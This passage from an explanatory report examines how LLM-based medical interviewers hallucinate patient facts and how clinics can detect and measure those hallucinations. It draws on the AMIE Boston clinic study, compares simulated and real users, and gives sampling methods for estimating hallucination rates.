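An instruction alone is not a reliable remedy, since GPT-4 already had an instruction to follow up vague replies. A cautionary prompt did help, however, in Omar and colleagues' tests with planted details. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models in AIPatient Arena also left at least one uncertain reply unclarified in most consultations.

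One of the clinic conversations shows how this could lead to a false record. A patient reported brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident. The chatbot asked how long both problems had lasted, and the patient answered "2 years". The chatbot moved on without asking which problem the patient meant. The transcript would seem to support a note that recorded two years of balance trouble, but the patient may have been talking about the patches.

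Li, Tauseef and colleagues rated the patients' replies and did not check any notes for hallucinations. A medical resident wrote the summaries for the doctors. The study is therefore good evidence that clarification improves the information the interviewer gets, but it doesn't show how many unsupported facts that prevents.

A clarifying question can also be leading. When one patient said she took "the pill", the professional asked whether she meant the oral contraceptive pill, and she said yes. That guess was very likely right, but asking "Which pill is that?" would have taken no longer and let the patient name it herself.

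### Reading the history back

The interviewer can also summarize what it has understood and ask the patient to correct it, which can reveal errors that the transcript doesn't show. *DiagLink* (2026), a system that collects histories for physicians, has patients review and amend the summary before submitting it. In the AMIE study, a similar step revealed a sign of bleeding but not the missing ibuprofen.

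These examples show that a read-back is practical and can bring out new facts. None of the studies discussed so far compares hallucination rates with and without one, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

A careless read-back can introduce errors. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) gives an example from the training of medical students. A patient said that pain had woken him in the early morning and had been constant and worsening since. The student restated this as "knife-like" pain that had lasted half an hour and was so severe that the patient could not straighten his back, none of which the patient had said. A language model could make the same mistake, and a patient in pain might agree with the false details.

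Reviewers should therefore check the read-back against the patient's earlier statements, as they would any question that asserts a fact. Patients can correct errors more easily if the interviewer reads back a few items at a time, starting with allergies and medicines. Asking what is wrong or missing is also better than asking "Is that correct?", which invites a quick yes.

### "Not asked" fields and cited turns

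A note form can also make it harder for the model to invent answers. Every field can start as "not asked", and the software can block changes to it until the interviewer has raised the topic. The form also needs a separate value for a patient who was asked but didn't know, because a clinician would follow up the two situations differently.

The evidence for such fields is encouraging but indirect. The CREOLA study's final form let GPT-4 mark information as not mentioned, and GPT-4 invented little. In the psychiatric study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o had a similar option but often gave definite answers about topics that had never come up. Letting a model leave a gap is evidently not enough for every model, so the software should control the field.

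The same rule has to apply to the simulated patient in a test. When Zhan and colleagues converted written cases into structured records, they required the value "None" for anything the source did not mention, to stop the model from inventing it. They did not test how much this helped. When asked about a symptom that was not in the record, their simulated patient could then deny having it, which turned missing information into a definite negative.

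A stricter form would also require a *cited turn* for every recorded fact, which is a link to the message where the patient stated it. Like the quotations that *AegisVox* requires, a link does not prove that the message supports the entry, so a person or a model judge still has to check. If the patient answered "no", the link must also include the question, because the answer can't be interpreted without it.

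Zhan and colleagues used a related rule for diagnoses. Each model had to give three findings in support of its answer, and a finding counted as hallucinated evidence if it had not appeared in the interview. The share of cases with three sound findings was on average 24.36 percentage points lower after an interview than when the model was given the full case. That share also falls when a finding is real but supports the diagnosis only weakly, so it is not a hallucination rate. Every interview used the rule, so the study can't show whether requiring models to cite findings makes them invent less.

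The study's term "hallucinated reasoning" has yet another meaning: a correct diagnosis without complete evidence, even if the model invented nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.4% of the diagnoses right but gave fully adequate evidence in 42.5% of cases, so at least 6.9% of its cases meet this definition.

Links to the source data make errors quicker to find, even if they don't change what the model writes. The system in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) shows the source data beside each summary for this reason.

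### Tired patients and emergencies

Required headings, clarifications and read-backs lengthen the interview. Gong and colleagues warn that long consultations can tire patients, but they counted questions and did not measure fatigue. In the Toronto clinic, the chat usually took 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers approached only patients who expected to wait more than half an hour. People answering questions in an app at home may be less willing to spend that long.

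Fatigue could also make the record less accurate. A tired patient may answer "no" to everything, and the interviewer will record false negatives that match the transcript. Asking about allergies and current medicines early reduces the harm if the patient loses interest or leaves.

In an emergency, the extra minutes of questioning can be dangerous. Information gain is a poor guide here because it depends on how likely a disease is but not on how much harm it does. If a patient with chest pain has a 2% chance of a torn aorta, even a question that settled whether the aorta was torn would gain only 0.14 bits, half as much as the question about stairs. Chiu and colleagues report that the models they tested often failed to rule out urgent conditions.

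*Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (2025) describes an interviewer for emergency departments that arranges its questions as a branching graph and adds or drops branches after each reply. In a preliminary evaluation with physicians, the interviewer improved efficiency, usability and data quality, but these results don't show that it hallucinates less or avoids dangerous delay.

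A safer design keeps the emergency rule separate from the rules for choosing questions. Certain answers, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body, should end the interview and alert a clinician at once, even if many headings remain. The note will then have many fields marked "not asked", so the clinician can see which questions still need an answer. The Japanese stroke benchmark similarly combined its limit of 20 questions with an instruction to stop promptly in an emergency.

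## How to check histories taken from real patients

A clinic can check a real patient's history only against the transcript, any medical records it already holds, and the patient's memory, because a real patient doesn't come with a case record.

A patient's memory can be wrong. A man might tell the interviewer that he takes 20 mg of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, when the box at home says 40 mg. A note listing 20 mg matches the transcript, so it isn't a hallucination, but the dose is still wrong. The clinic needs two checks. Comparing the note with the transcript finds the interviewer's errors, and going over the important facts with the patient can also find the patient's own. A clinician who reads only the note will probably miss both kinds of error, because a wrong entry looks the same as a correct one.

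### The AMIE study at a Boston clinic

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. A March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes the method in detail.

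AMIE interviewed adults by text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. It summarized the patient's history and invited corrections. Unlike the guardrailed version, it then suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician. After the chat, it wrote a summary, which the clinic sent to the clinician with the transcript. A hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended the appointment.

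A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The physicians never stopped a chat. Afterwards, they spoke to each patient and corrected any errors or hallucinations they had noticed.

The preprint describes three times a physician commented on a chat's content. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that a past operation was still to come. Reports on the published version give higher figures. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, one conversation contained a hallucination and five had clinical information added.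 Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. The hallucination is probably AMIE's error about the operation date, which would be a contradicted fact.

One hallucination in 98 interviews should be read as a minimum. The preprint does not list hallucinations among its outcomes, and the survey physicians completed after each chat covered safety interruptions. Someone watching for danger may not notice a wrong dose or a changed date. The outcomes also don't include comparing AMIE's summaries with the transcripts, so an invented "no known drug allergies" in a summary would not have counted.

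Another part of the study suggests that the written output needs its own check. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the diagnoses and plans in a standard format to hide which came from AMIE, with instructions to add and remove nothing. Reviewers checked 30 of AMIE's rewritten outputs and found clinically significant new information in one and a significant change in two. These texts were not histories, but summarizing a history gives a model more freedom than reformatting a short list.

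Physicians who later rated the conversations were mostly very positive about the history taking. They judged the questions inadequate on past illness in two cases, on family history in four and on medicines in one. In another 43 cases, AMIE left out family history and the physicians considered this acceptable. Leaving it out may be sensible for a sore throat, but the note should then say that nobody asked about family history.

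The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE makes fewer errors than a nurse or a questionnaire, or whether its interviews improve care. It could have estimated AMIE's own hallucination rate without one, but only if reviewers had checked every chat and summary systematically. The president of Britain's Royal College of GPs told Hits Radio that the study also can't show how safe AMIE would be without close supervision by a doctor.

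The patients were probably easier to interview than average. The clinic excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and participants needed a computer and had to speak English as their main language. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed longer chats, partly because they had long medicine lists and complicated histories. Those lists and histories also give a model more facts to get wrong.

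Brodeur and colleagues also tracked AMIE's working list of diagnoses at each turn. The list improved with further turns in conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, but not in the others. This is weak evidence that longer interviews help, because sorting conversations by outcome partly creates this pattern. AMIE's confidence rose whether or not it was right, which is another reason not to end an interview based on confidence alone.

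The clinicians were supposed to read the material before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to. Several told interviewers that AMIE had changed the visit from gathering information to verifying it. Verifying is a useful safeguard, but the study did not record which facts the clinicians found to be wrong.

### Simulated users did better than real people

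Rates from simulated interviews may not apply in a clinic. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to act out. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. All participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers then repeated the test with language models in place of people.

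| | People using a model | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing the level of care, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. In the level-of-care results, however, simulated users were always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, which would make the relationship look weak even if people found the same scenarios hard. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

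Bean and colleagues did not measure invented facts about patients. Their participants had no real symptoms and were asking for advice instead of answering an interviewer's questions. Any conclusion about hallucination rates is therefore an inference, but simulation could plausibly make those rates look too low, because real people may leave out facts that an interviewer might then invent. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the person never supplied more.

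The earlier formula illustrates the possible effect. With the same illustrative error rates (10% for inventions and 2% for distortions), a note that needs 20 facts will contain 0.8 hallucinations on average if a simulated patient supplies 15 of those facts, and 1.2 if a real patient supplies only 10, even though the interviewer is equally reliable. A good interviewer might close part of the gap by asking a reticent patient more questions.

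Simulation is still a cheap way to find faults before patients encounter them. But a clinic should not assume that a simulated rate predicts the rate among its own patients, or that the system with the lowest simulated rate will do best with them.

### True details that looked invented

A reviewer can also mistake a true fact for a hallucination. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes how this happened to a general practitioner in Shenzhen with more than thirty years' experience. The practitioner, who co-wrote the paper, spent three months documenting his use of an AI assistant built into his hospital's office software.

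In one inpatient case, the assistant first ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, above inflammation of the spinal cord, the diagnosis specialists later supported. After the practitioner uploaded more records, the assistant justified its answer with a specific MRI finding in the lower spine. He did not remember seeing this in the radiology reports and assumed the assistant had made it up. He then found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note, which the assistant had not identified by name or date.

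The same lack of sources can hide the opposite error. When a model blends radiology reports, specialists' notes and its own inferences into one fluent paragraph, a guess can look as well supported as a scan result. Sun and Sun recommend showing the type and date of the source beside each important claim and separating what the records contain from what the model inferred. They also warn that checking takes time away from clinical reasoning.

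This is one clinician's account of one assistant, and it involved hospital records instead of patient interviews, so it can't show how common the problem is. But an intake app could easily cause the same confusion. In the chest-pain example, the man's age came from the booking form, so a reviewer who searched only the transcript would wrongly mark "58" as unsupported. Because some facts don't come from the interview, the link from a fact to its source has to be able to point to a form, a pharmacy list or an earlier letter, as well as to a turn in the transcript.

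### Which facts to confirm with the patient first

A clinician rarely has time to go through the whole note with the patient. The facts in this table are worth checking first because they are easy to get wrong and can directly affect treatment.

| Fact | What can go wrong | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | A false "none" can lead to a dangerous prescription, and a false allergy can rule out the best drug. | Ask which medicines have caused a reaction and what happened. |
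| Medicines | The list may include a drug the patient has stopped or omit one bought without a prescription. | Go through the boxes or a pharmacy list together. |
| Doses | The patient may misremember, or the model may add a common dose. | Read the strength from the label and ask how often the patient takes it. |
| Onset times | A vague or relative date may become a wrong exact one. | Ask when the patient last felt well, and check the day against a calendar. |
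| Recorded negatives | "Denies chest pain" may appear although nobody asked. | Find the question in the transcript or ask it now. |

The clinician should usually check allergies and medicines first, before anyone prescribes. In a suspected stroke, the onset time comes first, because it determines whether the patient can have a clot-dissolving drug. There are too many negatives to confirm one by one, so the clinician can concentrate on those that would change the plan if false.

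Another reason to check dates is that in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time, rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. The tasks were not patient interviews, but AMIE made this kind of mistake about the operation.

When the patient corrects an entry, the clinic should record why it was wrong. If the transcript doesn't support the entry, the interviewer hallucinated it. Otherwise, the patient may have misremembered, or the facts may have changed since the interview. One patient in the AMIE study, for example, missed the appointment because the symptoms had already gone away. A clinic that doesn't separate these cases might replace a model that had recorded everything correctly.

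### How to sample notes against transcripts

Patients can't catch every error, and clinicians may report only the most obvious ones. A regular sample of notes gives a fairer estimate of the hallucination rate:

1. Draw the notes at random from all completed interviews, not just those that someone complained about.
2. Give reviewers the full transcript and everything else the interviewer could see, such as the booking form and earlier records.
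3. Have the reviewers list the important facts in the transcript before they read the note, so that they also notice omissions.
4. Use two independent reviewers and a third for disagreements, as Asgari and colleagues did.
5. Count the notes with at least one hallucination, and count those with a dangerous one separately.
6. Start a new sample whenever the model, the prompt or the note form changes.

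After 50 interviews in the AMIE study, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine two models, with only about 50 interviews for each.

A random sample may also contain few of the patients most at risk of a bad note. A clinic can review more notes for people who take many medicines, but it should publish their error rate separately or weight the results so that the extra notes do not distort the overall rate.

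### How many clean notes are enough

Finding no hallucinations in a sample doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If a share *p* of all notes contains a hallucination, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a clinic samples 100 notes and all are clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of notes with errors is about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 notes would be entirely clean about one time in twenty.

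| Notes checked, all clean | Hallucination rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

None of the 100 AMIE chats was stopped for safety, but by the same calculation, up to 3% of such chats could still need to be stopped. With one hallucination in 98 interviews, the true rate could be nearly 5%, even if the physicians noticed every hallucination.

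The bound assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only half of the affected notes and find no errors in 100 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The clinic can estimate how much its reviewers miss by adding known errors to copies of some notes and mixing these copies into the sample.

The clinic also has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps checking until it has a run of 100 clean notes, it may eventually get one by chance, even from an unreliable system. The bound applies only to the group sampled. If 20 of the 100 patients took five or more medicines, the rate in that group could still be 14%, even if all 20 notes were clean.

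A clinic that checks ten notes a week needs 30 weeks to bring the bound down to 1%, and the supplier may update the model before then. Clinics that use the same version with similar patients could reach 300 notes sooner by pooling their samples.
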